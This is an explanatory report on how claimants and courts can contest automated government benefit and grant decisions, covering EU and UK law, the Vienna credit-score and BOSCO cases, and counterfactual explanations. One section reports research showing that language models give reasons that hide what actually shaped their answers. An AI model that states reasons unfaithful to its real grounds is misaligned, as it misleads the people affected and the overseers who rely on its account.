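# Using AI to contest automated government decisions: tools for claimants and courts

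## How automated government decisions are made and appealed

Public bodies decide who gets unemployment pay, home care, a permit or a research grant, and in many countries software now does part of that work. An automated decision is one about a person that software makes, or that an official makes by largely following the software's output. The agency is the public body responsible for the decision, the claimant is the person or organisation that objects to it, and the reviewer is whoever looks at it again (an appeals officer inside the agency, a tribunal, a court or an ombudsman). Claimants and reviewers together form the reviewing side. As agencies adopt AI, lawyers and officials have begun to ask whether the reviewing side needs it too.

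In March 2025 a minister told the British Parliament that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the country's main benefits, had deployed 58 automations. Of these, 38 were still active, and together they had handled 44.46 million claims, according to Counsel, the barristers' magazine.

Officials made wrong decisions before automation, and they still do. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by the US government's own measure, 34% of food assistance refusals in 2019 and 45% in 2023 were inaccurate or procedurally defective. When decisions are automated, a software error recurs in every case of the same type, and the reason for a result may be in code or a trained model that neither the claimant nor the caseworker can read.

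### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind of automated decision system is a set of fixed rules in code. A programmer turns the conditions in a statute or policy into instructions of the form "if A, then B", and the computer works through them. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, a lecture he gave as a justice of the UK Supreme Court, Sales (2025) gives the example of a grant towards pensioners' electricity bills, where a program could check eligibility with no human involved. He does not count such systems as AI.

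Australia uses fixed rules to allocate care for older people. An assessor records answers in a digital application, the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm then sorts the person into a funding level. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes this as a "rules-based algorithm". The tool combines 11 questionnaires, each with its own error rate, and Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that these errors compound. If each questionnaire were wrong for one person in twenty, independently of the others, about 43% of people would have an error in at least one, though not every error would change their funding level.

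Fixed rules give the same answer to the same inputs, and anyone who has the rules can in principle redo the calculation by hand, but the rules are hard to get. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, called the tool a "technological black box" in a report on 26 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman welcomed the information about the algorithm that the health department had published three weeks earlier, but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

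A statistical score is based on patterns in past cases rather than on conditions someone has written down. A program finds which features of cases with known outcomes went with fraud (or with approval) and gives each new case a score, and the agency sets the threshold above which a score triggers action. Since about 2022 the DWP has scored requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, with a model trained on past fraudulent requests, and staff look at those above the threshold. In November 2026 the department was testing another model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), and said that staff would make every decision. A month earlier, in a written answer published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), it had denied using machine learning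 "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The statements are compatible, because selecting a claim for review is not the same as referring it for fraud investigation. But a claimant selected by a score has to go through a review that others avoid, and she may never learn why.

Predicting fraud from scores produces some errors even when the scores are accurate. If eight in ten people with a given score committed fraud, the other two get the same score even though they did not. Wisconsin trained a model on four million decided unemployment claims and used its scores to release payments that were on hold. State auditors later projected error rates between 5.5% and 26.8%, depending on the week, and found that the agency had relied only on its initial testing. Officials stressed that the tool did not deny anyone's claim.

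Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can work with the letters, statements and transcripts in a file, which the other two methods cannot handle. Nevada's unemployment agency has used one to gather the data on a claim and recommend an outcome, which a staff member then considers. In 2024 the agency agreed a $1 million contract with Google for a second tool, which reads the transcript and evidence from an appeal hearing and recommends a decision. Officials estimated that it would cut the time per case from "several hours to just five minutes". The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used a cruder method. Its staff described using ChatGPT and a list of keywords to choose federal grants to cancel. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reported that a judge ruled the cancellations unlawful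 in May 2026.

Language models' mistakes tend to be fluently written. When Ho and colleagues asked South Dakota's benefits chatbot which past earnings would count for someone unemployed from October 2018 to January 2019, it gave a period running to June 2019, months after the unemployment had ended.

### A worked case

To illustrate the steps of a challenge, suppose a benefit pays a fixed monthly amount, reduced by one unit for each unit of monthly income above 500. A woman earns 3,000 a month for four months. She then loses her job and draws the full benefit for eight months, with no income.

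The agency's program receives only the claimant's total income for the year, 12,000, from the tax authority. It divides this by twelve and treats her as having earned 1,000 each month. On that basis, her benefit should have been 500 lower in each of the eight months she received it, so the agency demands back 8 × 500 = 4,000. She actually had no income in those eight months, so her benefit should not have been reduced and she owes nothing.

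The error is hard to see because the annual total and the arithmetic are both right. The program spreads her wages evenly over the year, which moves 8,000 of them into months when she earned nothing. Someone who earned a steady 1,000 a month all year while drawing the full benefit for eight months really would owe 4,000, and the program cannot distinguish the two cases. It also misses some debts. Anyone who earned 6,000 or less in the year averages 500 or less a month and never gets a demand, even if she earned it all in two months on full benefit. Australia's Robodebt scheme used this kind of averaging to raise welfare debts.

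### The stages of a challenge

A challenge starts with the notice, the letter or online message that tells the claimant what the agency has decided. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), based on a workshop of officials, technologists and lawyers, recommends that a notice be detailed enough for a person to understand how the agency reached the decision and what she must present to contest it. A letter that gives only the sum, 4,000, explains neither. The woman in the example knows that the figure is wrong but not that it came from an average, so she cannot know that a few months of payslips would disprove it.

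In many systems, the next step is internal reconsideration, in which an official of the same agency reviews the decision. Universal Credit claimants must do this before they can appeal. Reconsideration is cheap, can be quick, and works well for errors such as a mistyped date. It works badly when the method is at fault, because an official who enters the same annual income into the same program will get 4,000 again. In American unemployment insurance, a case can go straight from the first decision to a hearing before an administrative law judge, and either the worker or the former employer may appeal.

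That hearing is a merits review, in which the reviewer asks whether the decision was correct and can replace it. In Britain, a tribunal does this. *You reap what you code* (2023), by the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), lists what a fair process needs: information on how to challenge, a chance to make representations at each appropriate stage, timely decisions and access to an independent tribunal. The woman brings her payslips, and the tribunal applies the rule month by month and finds that she owes nothing, without having to examine the program.

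Merits review is of little use if the reviewer cannot depart from the software's result. Australian aged-care assessors have no legal authority to replace that result, even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman recommended changing the law to allow this. The department only "noted" the recommendation, but the government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. According to Aged Care Guide, an opposition bill would go further and let qualified assessors vary the output. *Challenging the Machine*, a Lawfare article on Landau and colleagues' workshop, uses disability benefits to illustrate a broader principle that came out of the event. If the statute promises help where there is "medical necessity", the claimant must be able to prove necessity with facts that the program did not collect.

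At the last stage, judicial review, the court considers a narrower question, normally whether the decision was lawful rather than whether it was right. In English law, Sales explains, the court looks for an unfair procedure, a decision outside the agency's legal powers, or one beyond the range of reasonable responses. American courts reviewing federal agencies ask, among other things, whether a decision was "arbitrary" or lacked substantial evidence. For the woman in the example, the issue would be whether the agency may lawfully infer monthly income from an annual total. If the court rules that it may not, it will usually set the decision aside and leave the agency to decide again, so she may wait longer for her answer than she would at a tribunal. But the ruling applies to everyone who received a demand based on the same averaging method.

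US claimants can also argue that the procedure itself denied them the due process the Constitution guarantees. Under the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, judges weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrongful loss (and how far extra safeguards would reduce it) and the government's interest, including cost. Ho and colleagues argue that judges cannot do this weighing if the agency has never measured its system's error rate, because nobody can quantify the risk of a wrongful loss.

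Who has to prove what depends on the stage and on what the agency is trying to do. The details differ between countries and statutes, but usually whoever wants to change the existing position must justify the change. A person applying for a benefit must show that she meets the conditions. An agency that wants money back must show that it overpaid. In the example, it would need evidence of income above 500 in the months in question, which an average does not provide. A claimant in judicial review must show a legal error. In practice, a demand letter can reverse the rule, because the debt stands unless the woman disproves it.

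### What each side holds

The claimant has only a letter, while the agency has the claimant's records, the program, a contract with the company that built it, and the results of thousands of similar cases. The agency also has staff to review claims. According to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), the department aimed to have the equivalent of 5,930 full-time agents checking Universal Credit claims by March 2025, some of them employed by a contractor, and had reviewed over a million claims by then.

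Landau and colleagues note that many people on low incomes cannot pay a lawyer, that free legal services have very little capacity, and that an appeal means paperwork and hours away from work or from caring for someone. Specialists also struggle to find out how the systems work. In a letter before legal action that the legal charity Public Law Project (2024) published, lawyers for the charity Work Rights Centre said that they had learned about the DWP's automation from public reports, a parliamentary debate, written answers and freedom-of-information replies. They believed that the department was giving claims risk scores based on "certain undisclosed factors". Public Law Project also keeps a register of government automation, which in September 2025 listed nine tools in welfare administration, none rated above medium for transparency.

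The most important evidence may come from the thousands of similar cases. An agency can count how many of its demands rest on an averaged income and how many it withdrew after the claimant produced payslips. Each claimant sees only her own demand and cannot tell whether an error is rare or comes from a faulty method. For this reason, Landau and colleagues want agencies to monitor the volume and nature of challenges, since a high rate may point to a flaw in the system, but this relies on the agency to act on evidence against itself.

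Organised claimants with lawyers can learn more about how a decision was made. In a lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants, the plaintiffs obtained depositions and internal records through discovery, the American process that compels parties to hand over evidence. According to the American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026), these exposed the role of DOGE staff. In English judicial review, the duty of candour similarly obliges an agency to give the court all relevant material that explains its decision. But an agency cannot disclose an explanation it does not have. Sales warns that officials may themselves be unable to explain an opaque system's output, and Wisconsin's agency had no proper procedure for monitoring its model's accuracy.

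Claimants sometimes have information that the agency lacks, as the woman in the example does about which months she worked. When a dispute depends on such facts, a plain letter and a tribunal willing to look at payslips may be enough. Her papers will not help her contest a fraud score or an aged-care classification if she cannot work out how it was produced.

### Where AI could enter on the reviewing side

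Claimants can use a language model to put an official letter into plain words, find the rule, draft the appeal and check the sum. Given the benefit rule and twelve payslips, it could show the woman in the example that she owes nothing. But the model has only the information she can give it, so if the letter leaves out the averaging, the model can at best guess at it.

Tribunals and courts could also use tools to summarise files, compare a case with earlier ones, or recalculate an award with an independent program that applies the same legal rules. Nevada's appeals tool is one example, although the state that bought it also makes the original decisions. Officials there say that the referees who hear appeals review every recommendation and investigate those they disagree with.

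The remaining possibility is an independent technical examiner, either an expert or a public body, who gets access to the agency's system and tests it, with or without AI. Wisconsin's state auditors came close to this role. The Australian Ombudsman did not, because its investigation never tested whether the aged-care results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. A separate independent review of the algorithms should report in the first half of 2027. In the income example, the examiner could run the test in an afternoon by entering two people with the same 12,000 a year and the same eight months on benefit, one paid evenly over the year and the other in four months. The program would send both of them a demand for 4,000.

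## What an agency must explain, and what the explanation proves

The law may require an agency to tell the woman in the income example that it averaged her earnings, depending on where she lives, how much of the decision an official made, and sometimes whether the program counts as AI.

### Rights in force in late 2026

The broadest right is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which binds public bodies as well as companies. Article 15 lets anyone ask an organisation that processes their data (the "controller") for a copy of it, normally free and within a month. If the controller makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, and allows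 them only where they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency can argue that it does not apply when an official takes the final decision. If that argument succeeds, the claimant also loses the right to information about the logic. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by holding that a score is itself a decision if its recipient relies heavily on it. A fraud score that caseworkers nearly always follow might therefore qualify, but the claimant would need to show how often they follow it, and only the agency has those figures.

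Article 22(3) of the GDPR guarantees the right to contest an automated decision, and to have a human step in, only where the controller relies on a contract or on consent. Agencies usually rely instead on a law that authorises the decision, and that law must supply its own safeguards. Article 23 also lets member states restrict the right of access by legislation for certain public purposes, including social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

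These articles still apply as written, although the EU may soon amend them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet settled its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), and negotiations between the institutions cannot start until it does. In mid-November, Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) still described the changes as planned. The Commission's original text would let a controller refuse an access request made for purposes other than protecting the requester's data. An agency could try to use that to refuse a claimant who wants her file for an appeal.

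Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, even if an official signs them. The person affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include deciding who gets public benefits. But the Act's definition of AI leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people. A program that divides an annual income by twelve is therefore outside Article 86, though the GDPR may cover it.

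It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect a few days earlier and postponed part of the Act, partly because technical standards were late. The rules for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* limits this delay to Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3.

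Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its face it has applied since August. An agency could reply that the rule classifying Annex III systems as "high-risk" is in Chapter III, so Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027. The first reading seems more natural, since legislators who wanted to delay Article 86 could have listed it among the postponed provisions, but a court would have to decide. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them is in Section 3 of Chapter III, so it is postponed. Until it applies, someone may have a right to an explanation without anyone having to tell her that such a system was involved.

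Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. The new articles generally allow solely automated significant decisions, which Article 22 prohibited with exceptions, but keep the tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The controller must give the person information about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards cover decisions that a law authorises, so on this point British claimants are better off than those who rely on the EU text.

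Claimants still have to show that there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The DWP says that staff make every decision on the Universal Credit claims its new model selects. If their involvement is meaningful, the new articles do not apply.

Older British rules on reasons apply whether or not a decision is automated. A benefit claimant whose notice gives no reasons can ask for a written statement of them. English common law has no general duty to give reasons, but judges impose one where fairness requires it, and they expect the reasons to be clear enough for the loser to see why she lost.

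The United States has no general counterpart to Article 15. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients notice of its reasons, and a hearing, before it stops their payments. The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to state briefly why they have refused an application. Under the *Chenery* doctrine, which dates from 1943, a court may uphold a federal agency's decision only on the grounds that the agency itself gave, so an agency that gave a bad reason can lose even if a better one existed. But states run unemployment insurance under their own procedural laws, and the Supreme Court has left open whether due process protects first-time applicants as well as people already receiving a benefit. None of these rules specifies how much an agency must explain about how a computer program reached its result.

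### The Vienna credit score

The most detailed answer to that question is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). The case concerned a private credit score, but the Court's interpretation also covers agencies because Article 15 applies to them.

A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it claimed that anything more was a trade secret. The information it sent her showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal. In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had broken Article 15(1)(h). Vienna's city council had to enforce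 that ruling but declined because it thought the company had already done enough, and CK took the council to court.

The Vienna court asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also produce the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was true.

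The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of an automated decision, because they can contest it effectively only if they understand the reasons for it. The controller must describe concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can tell which of their data it used.

Handing over an algorithm does not meet this standard, because most people cannot understand a complex formula or a description of every step. A controller also cannot refuse to explain its system because it is too complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. The company also had to explain why the result it sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal.

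For a claimant with a statistician, the expert's list would have been more useful than a plain description. She could use the formula and her own values to recalculate the score, and other people's scores to detect a formula invented after the event. The Court did not prohibit disclosure of the formula, but it did not require it as part of the minimum explanation. Unless a court investigates further, CK has to trust the company's own account. In 2025, Spain's Supreme Court went further and ordered the government, under the law on access to public information, to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets an electricity discount.

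The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, because the balance of interests depends on each case and a legislature cannot settle it in advance. A controller that considers the information secret, or that would have to reveal other people's data, must instead give it to the data protection authority or the court. That body examines the material, weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, going no further than she needs for an effective remedy, but a trade secret does not justify withholding everything.

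If an agency bought a fraud score from a company that treats the weights as secret, the agency would have to send the weights to the judge. She might show the claimant the factors and whether each raised or lowered his score, and withhold the exact weights, which a competitor could copy. But the judge may understand the formula no better than the claimant does, which is why the Vienna court needed an expert. Publishing a fraud rule can also help fraudsters avoid it, which gives agencies a reason for secrecy that did not arise in CK's case.

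The procedure is too slow for a benefit claimant who has a month to appeal. CK won her ruling in October 2019, the Court of Justice gave its answer in February 2025, and the case then went back to Vienna.

### What an explanation can prove

The Court's suggestion, telling someone what change in her data would have changed the result, is what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. An example is "you would have got the loan if your income had been 5,000 higher". A program can usually find one by searching for a small change to the inputs that reverses the decision, without anyone having to understand how the model works.

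Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask whether counterfactual explanations help people to demand that a decision be revoked. In their view, the information needs only to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. Counterfactuals can do this in cases of discrimination. A job applicant who learns that she would have got an interview if she had been white has a strong complaint. But many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, and the organisation chooses which to send. It could tell her, just as truthfully, that she would have got the interview with another year's experience.

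Changing one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination. A model might reject a non-white woman, and still reject her if only her sex or only her race were different, but accept a white man with the same record. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test every combination of characteristics. Two yes-or-no characteristics need three tests, five need 31 and ten need 1,023.

Counterfactuals are least useful when the error is outside the model. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank rejects a mortgage application because its figure for the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is too high. The figure is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical slip, an outdated record or a faulty formula. If the bank told her that she needed a ratio below a certain level, she could work out that hers already was and notice the error. But such errors are more or less random, and the counterfactual she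 receives may not mention the ratio.

The income example is harder still. An obvious counterfactual is "if you had earned 6,000 last year, you would owe nothing". This is true of the program, but it suggests to the woman that she earned too much. Checking the data does not help, because she did earn 12,000. The description of the procedure that the Court of Justice requires would show her that the agency divided her income by twelve. To win, she still needs to know that the law counts income in the month she earned it, which a description of the program would not normally include.

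Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set a stricter test by asking what evidence should make a decision-maker reverse its decision. They judge the decision by the decision-maker's own standard. Suppose an agency acts when the probability of fraud is above a threshold, τ. For a person with features x, the correct decision depends on whether the true probability, p(x), exceeds τ. The agency has only a model's estimate of that probability and a record of the features, and either can be wrong. The decision is open to challenge if it differs from the one that the true probability and the true features would give.

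Suppose a claimant learns that the model would have cleared someone almost identical to her. If two such similar people should get the same result, the model is wrong about one of them, but that could be the other person. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere close to her case. They reach similar or weaker results for two other popular techniques, LIME and Anchors. LIME estimates how each feature pushes the result up or down, and Anchors looks for a set of features that is enough to produce the result.

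Some evidence does justify reversal, in their view. If a claimant proves that an entry in her record is wrong and that correcting it changes the result, the agency can defend its decision only by doubting its own model. To find out whether the result changes, she needs to see the record and be able to run the program on the corrected version. A claimant can also offer evidence that the program never considered, such as the woman's payslips or, for a student accused of cheating, earlier drafts.

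Their least familiar proposal uses disagreement between models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Say an agency trains 100 of these, and 70 flag the claimant as a likely fraudster while 30 clear her. Either the 70 or the 30 must be wrong, so a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

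This assumes that her record is accurate and that the agency has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. Agreement between the models would prove little, since they could all have learned the same mistake from the same data. A 30% risk might be tolerable for a score that only selects claims for review, but would be hard to defend for one that stops payments. In practice, a claimant also cannot train the 100 models herself. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to this information, because it calls for controllers to minimise errors and does not limit explanations to existing techniques. The Court of Justice has not gone that far. It was willing to accept a counterfactual as intelligible, but did not consider how little it might prove.

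Judging an agency by its own standards also means that an unlawful rule can pass. If an agency believes that averaging is the right way to calculate income, a program that averages income does what the agency wanted. The claimant needs a tribunal or court that applies the statute rather than the agency's own standards.

### When a language model writes the reasons

Language models can produce a plausible reason for almost any decision, whether or not that reason influenced it. Researchers call a stated reason "faithful" if it reflects what led to the decision. To test this, they change a detail that should make no difference, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the model mentions the detail.

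In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models chose A more often, and their accuracy on a set of 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, the models defended the wrong option on its merits and almost never mentioned the pattern. In a separate test on social stereotypes, they justified stereotyped answers without acknowledging the stereotype.

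Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Current models are several generations ahead, so these rates may no longer hold. An agency that wants to rely on a model's reasons could run the same test on the model it uses.

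An unfaithful reason can waste a claimant's appeal. Suppose a model recommends refusing unemployment benefit because of something irrelevant, such as the claimant's clumsy English, but gives "insufficient evidence of job search" as the reason. She will spend her time collecting evidence of job applications. This may not hurt her much at a merits review, because the tribunal decides for itself whether she looked for work. It is more serious in judicial review, where the court examines the agency's stated reasons. The *Chenery* doctrine makes little sense if those were not the reasons for the decision.

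An official who reads the file and agrees with the model's draft can fairly adopt its reasons as his own. That is harder to believe if he spends only five minutes on each case, as Nevada officials expected their appeals tool to allow. It would be safer if an official or a set of fixed rules made the decision and recorded the grounds, and the language model only put those grounds into plain words in the decision letter. The claimant could then compare the letter with the record.

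### The cheapest check

Many people with a wrong decision need only notice that the agency has the wrong address, the wrong number of children or last year's rent, and do not need to prove anything about a model. Defenders of explanations usually answer critics by saying that explanations are the easiest way to find such mistakes, because claimants know the facts and can check them in minutes.

Huang and Grote accept the point about cost but think an even simpler way to find this kind of error is to show people the record and ask whether it is correct. They say this guarantees that any error will be identified, which seems too optimistic, because people overlook things and may not know what a field called "income" is supposed to include. Still, someone who sees her own record is much more likely to find a wrong entry than someone who receives a counterfactual about a different entry.

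The legal right to this check is also stronger. In the Vienna case, the Court of Justice pointed out that the right to verify one's data comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), not from the provision on automated decisions. It therefore applies even if an official made the final decision, in which case the agency might not have to explain the logic.

Agencies could print the data in the notice so that claimants don't have to request it, and they should include the program's intermediate figures as well as its inputs. The woman in the income example would find nothing wrong with an annual total of 12,000, but she would immediately see the error if the notice listed an income of 1,000 for each month. With a fraud score, however, a claimant could confirm every entry in her file and still not know whether the score is right.

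## Obtaining the code, data and prompts behind a decision

A claimant who has confirmed every entry in her file and still thinks a score is wrong needs evidence that only the agency or its supplier has. What she should ask for depends on where she suspects the error is, and the source code is often not the best thing to request first.

### What to ask for

| Material | What it can reveal | Who usually has it |
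|---|---|---|
| Inputs (the data about the claimant) | A wrong entry, or a yearly total where the law needs monthly figures | The agency |
| Outputs (the score or recommendation, and the threshold) | How close the case was, and whether the official followed the software | The agency |
| Rules or model weights | A rule that departs from the statute, or a factor that should not count | The agency or the vendor |
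| Source code | A program that departs from its own specification | Often the vendor |
| Validation tests | Error rates, and groups for whom the system works badly | Whoever ran the tests, if anyone did |
| Logs | Which version ran, what the official saw and what he changed | The agency or the vendor |
| Prompts (the instructions to a language model) | The question that the model answered | The agency or the vendor |
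| Vendor contract | Who may inspect the system, and what the agency pays the vendor for | The agency |

The woman in the income example needs only the line of the rules that divides her annual income by twelve. If the rules are right but the program applies them incorrectly, she needs the code or the test results. To contest a fraud score, she would want the weights, the validation tests and the results of similar cases.

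*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) distinguishes three ways to use such material. A challenger can check whether the system processed her data correctly, compare her treatment with that of similar people, or test the system by changing the inputs. Comparison requires other people's records, which raises privacy problems that an agency can usually solve by removing names or giving only totals.

### Routes to the evidence

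Anyone can make a freedom-of-information request, whether or not they have a case, and an organisation can make one on behalf of everyone the system affects. British and US federal agencies normally have twenty working days to answer, though they often take longer. Freedom-of-information laws cover records that the agency holds, or that someone else holds for it, so they may not cover a vendor's own code. They also have exemptions for commercial secrets and for information that would help people break the law. A claimant with a month to appeal can rarely wait for the answer, let alone for a lawsuit over a refusal.

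Parties to ordinary American civil litigation can get more through discovery, which also lets each side question witnesses under oath before trial (a deposition). Lawsuits against federal agencies are usually narrower, because the court reviews the record that the agency compiled and allows further discovery only in unusual circumstances, such as when there are signs of bad faith. English courts seldom order disclosure in judicial review and rely instead on the agency's duty of candour. In a British benefit appeal, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) must send the tribunal the documents relevant to the case, but the department and the tribunal may both consider a program's specification irrelevant to one claimant's overpayment.

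A court can also let an expert inspect material that stays secret from everyone else. The EU's Court of Justice endorsed a version of this in the Vienna credit case. American courts use protective orders, which require the people who see the material to keep it confidential. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered that the defence in a murder case be allowed to examine the source code of TrueAllele, a program that had linked the defendant to a DNA sample. Its maker had offered to let an expert look at the code and take handwritten notes, provided he agreed to pay $1 million if anything leaked. The company estimated that reviewing all of the roughly 170,000 lines, at ten lines an hour, would take eight and a half years.

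A coding agent could help the reviewing side, because it can now work through a program of that size in hours. But an expert who may only take handwritten notes cannot send the code to an outside AI company. The expert would need a protective order that allows running a model on a court-approved computer, and someone would have to pay for that.

### BOSCO and the defence of secrecy

Electricity companies use Spain's BOSCO program to check whether a customer counts as vulnerable and qualifies for a discount on the bill. In 2018 Civio, a Spanish journalism and transparency organisation, built an app to help people through the complicated application process. Civio then received dozens of calls from people whom BOSCO had wrongly turned down, according to its *being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019).

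Civio's app and BOSCO applied the same legal rules, so when they disagreed about someone, at least one was wrong. Civio could not tell which from the disagreement alone, since it might have misread the law. To find out, it asked the responsible ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, the results of the tests that checked the program against it, the source code, and anything else that would show how the program worked. The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal. Civio complained to the national transparency council in November 2018, according to the judgment, Tribunal Supremo (2025). In February 2019 the council granted Civio the specification and the test results but not the code, which it considered protected by intellectual property law.

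The documents were enough to show that BOSCO was rejecting eligible people. Civio published the functional analysis and the use cases, which describe how the program should handle different applicants, and lists them in *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. Civio still wanted the code because the programmers may not have followed the specification.

An individual appeal was unlikely to produce any of this. El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo* explains that BOSCO's answer is only a step towards a private act, the electricity company's decision whether to apply the discount. Someone refused the discount would therefore rely on consumer law rather than sue the state in an administrative court. Consumer law could help with the bill, but it is not designed to examine government software.

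Civio lost in court in December 2021 and again in April 2024. The government had submitted two technical opinions. In one, the ministry's deputy head of information technology said that outsiders might use its computers to mine cryptocurrency or access applicants' personal data. In the other, an expert from the National Cryptologic Centre said that opening any source code creates vulnerabilities. Both courts accepted these risks without asking how likely they were in BOSCO's case.

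In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code. It held that an agency cannot rely on intellectual property or security as a blanket exemption and must show a specific risk, which a judge then weighs against the public interest. The government had never explained how disclosure would harm it as the program's owner. The Court also found that intellectual property deserves less protection when the state owns the software and does not sell it. The expert's security argument would have allowed agencies to refuse every request for source code. The Court thought agencies can generally foresee security risks and design for them, and that outside scrutiny can help find weaknesses. It also accepted that the code is separate from the applicants' data.

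Civio's account of the ruling lists several features of BOSCO that made the public interest in disclosure strong. The program decided automatically and gave no reasons, one error in it could deny the discount to thousands of people, and no independent authority checked such programs. An agency that uses a fraud score could try to argue that its case is different, because a list of the factors that trigger a fraud check might help people to cheat. Reading BOSCO's code would not, since the program applies conditions that are already public in the law.

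A vendor's trade secret is harder to overcome than the state's own copyright. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending, although its maker kept the weights secret. The defendant could check some of the answers that went into his score, but not how the tool had combined them.

Civio won, but the government had still not delivered the code by the end of 2025, and Civio made enforcing the ruling a goal for 2026. The delay was not unusual for Spain. Civio had counted 324 transparency rulings that central government bodies failed to follow, and 942 that regional and local bodies failed to follow, between 2015 and March 2025.

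Other agencies have not simply accepted the precedent. In August 2026 the Digital Freedom Fund, which finances digital-rights lawsuits, described a grant of 25,000 euros for Civio to record which public bodies refuse to comply and what arguments they use. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) lists algorithms in social security and public employment services among the targets.

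Another dispute was already in court, over an AI system that Galicia's regional government uses to match unemployed people with job offers. Civio had asked for the model. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) reports that the government and the regional transparency commission refused, arguing that publication would cost the region its "return on investment" and citing unspecified security problems. The Supreme Court had rejected vague security arguments a year earlier. The investment argument is a little different because it treats a public employment service's model as a commercial asset.

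### What witnesses revealed in two American cases

The lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants shows what a challenger can learn from prompts. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, ended more than 1,400 grants. Its letters gave recipients little explanation beyond saying that it was redirecting its funding to further the president's agenda. Scholarly organisations sued and learned through discovery how DOGE staff had chosen which grants to end.

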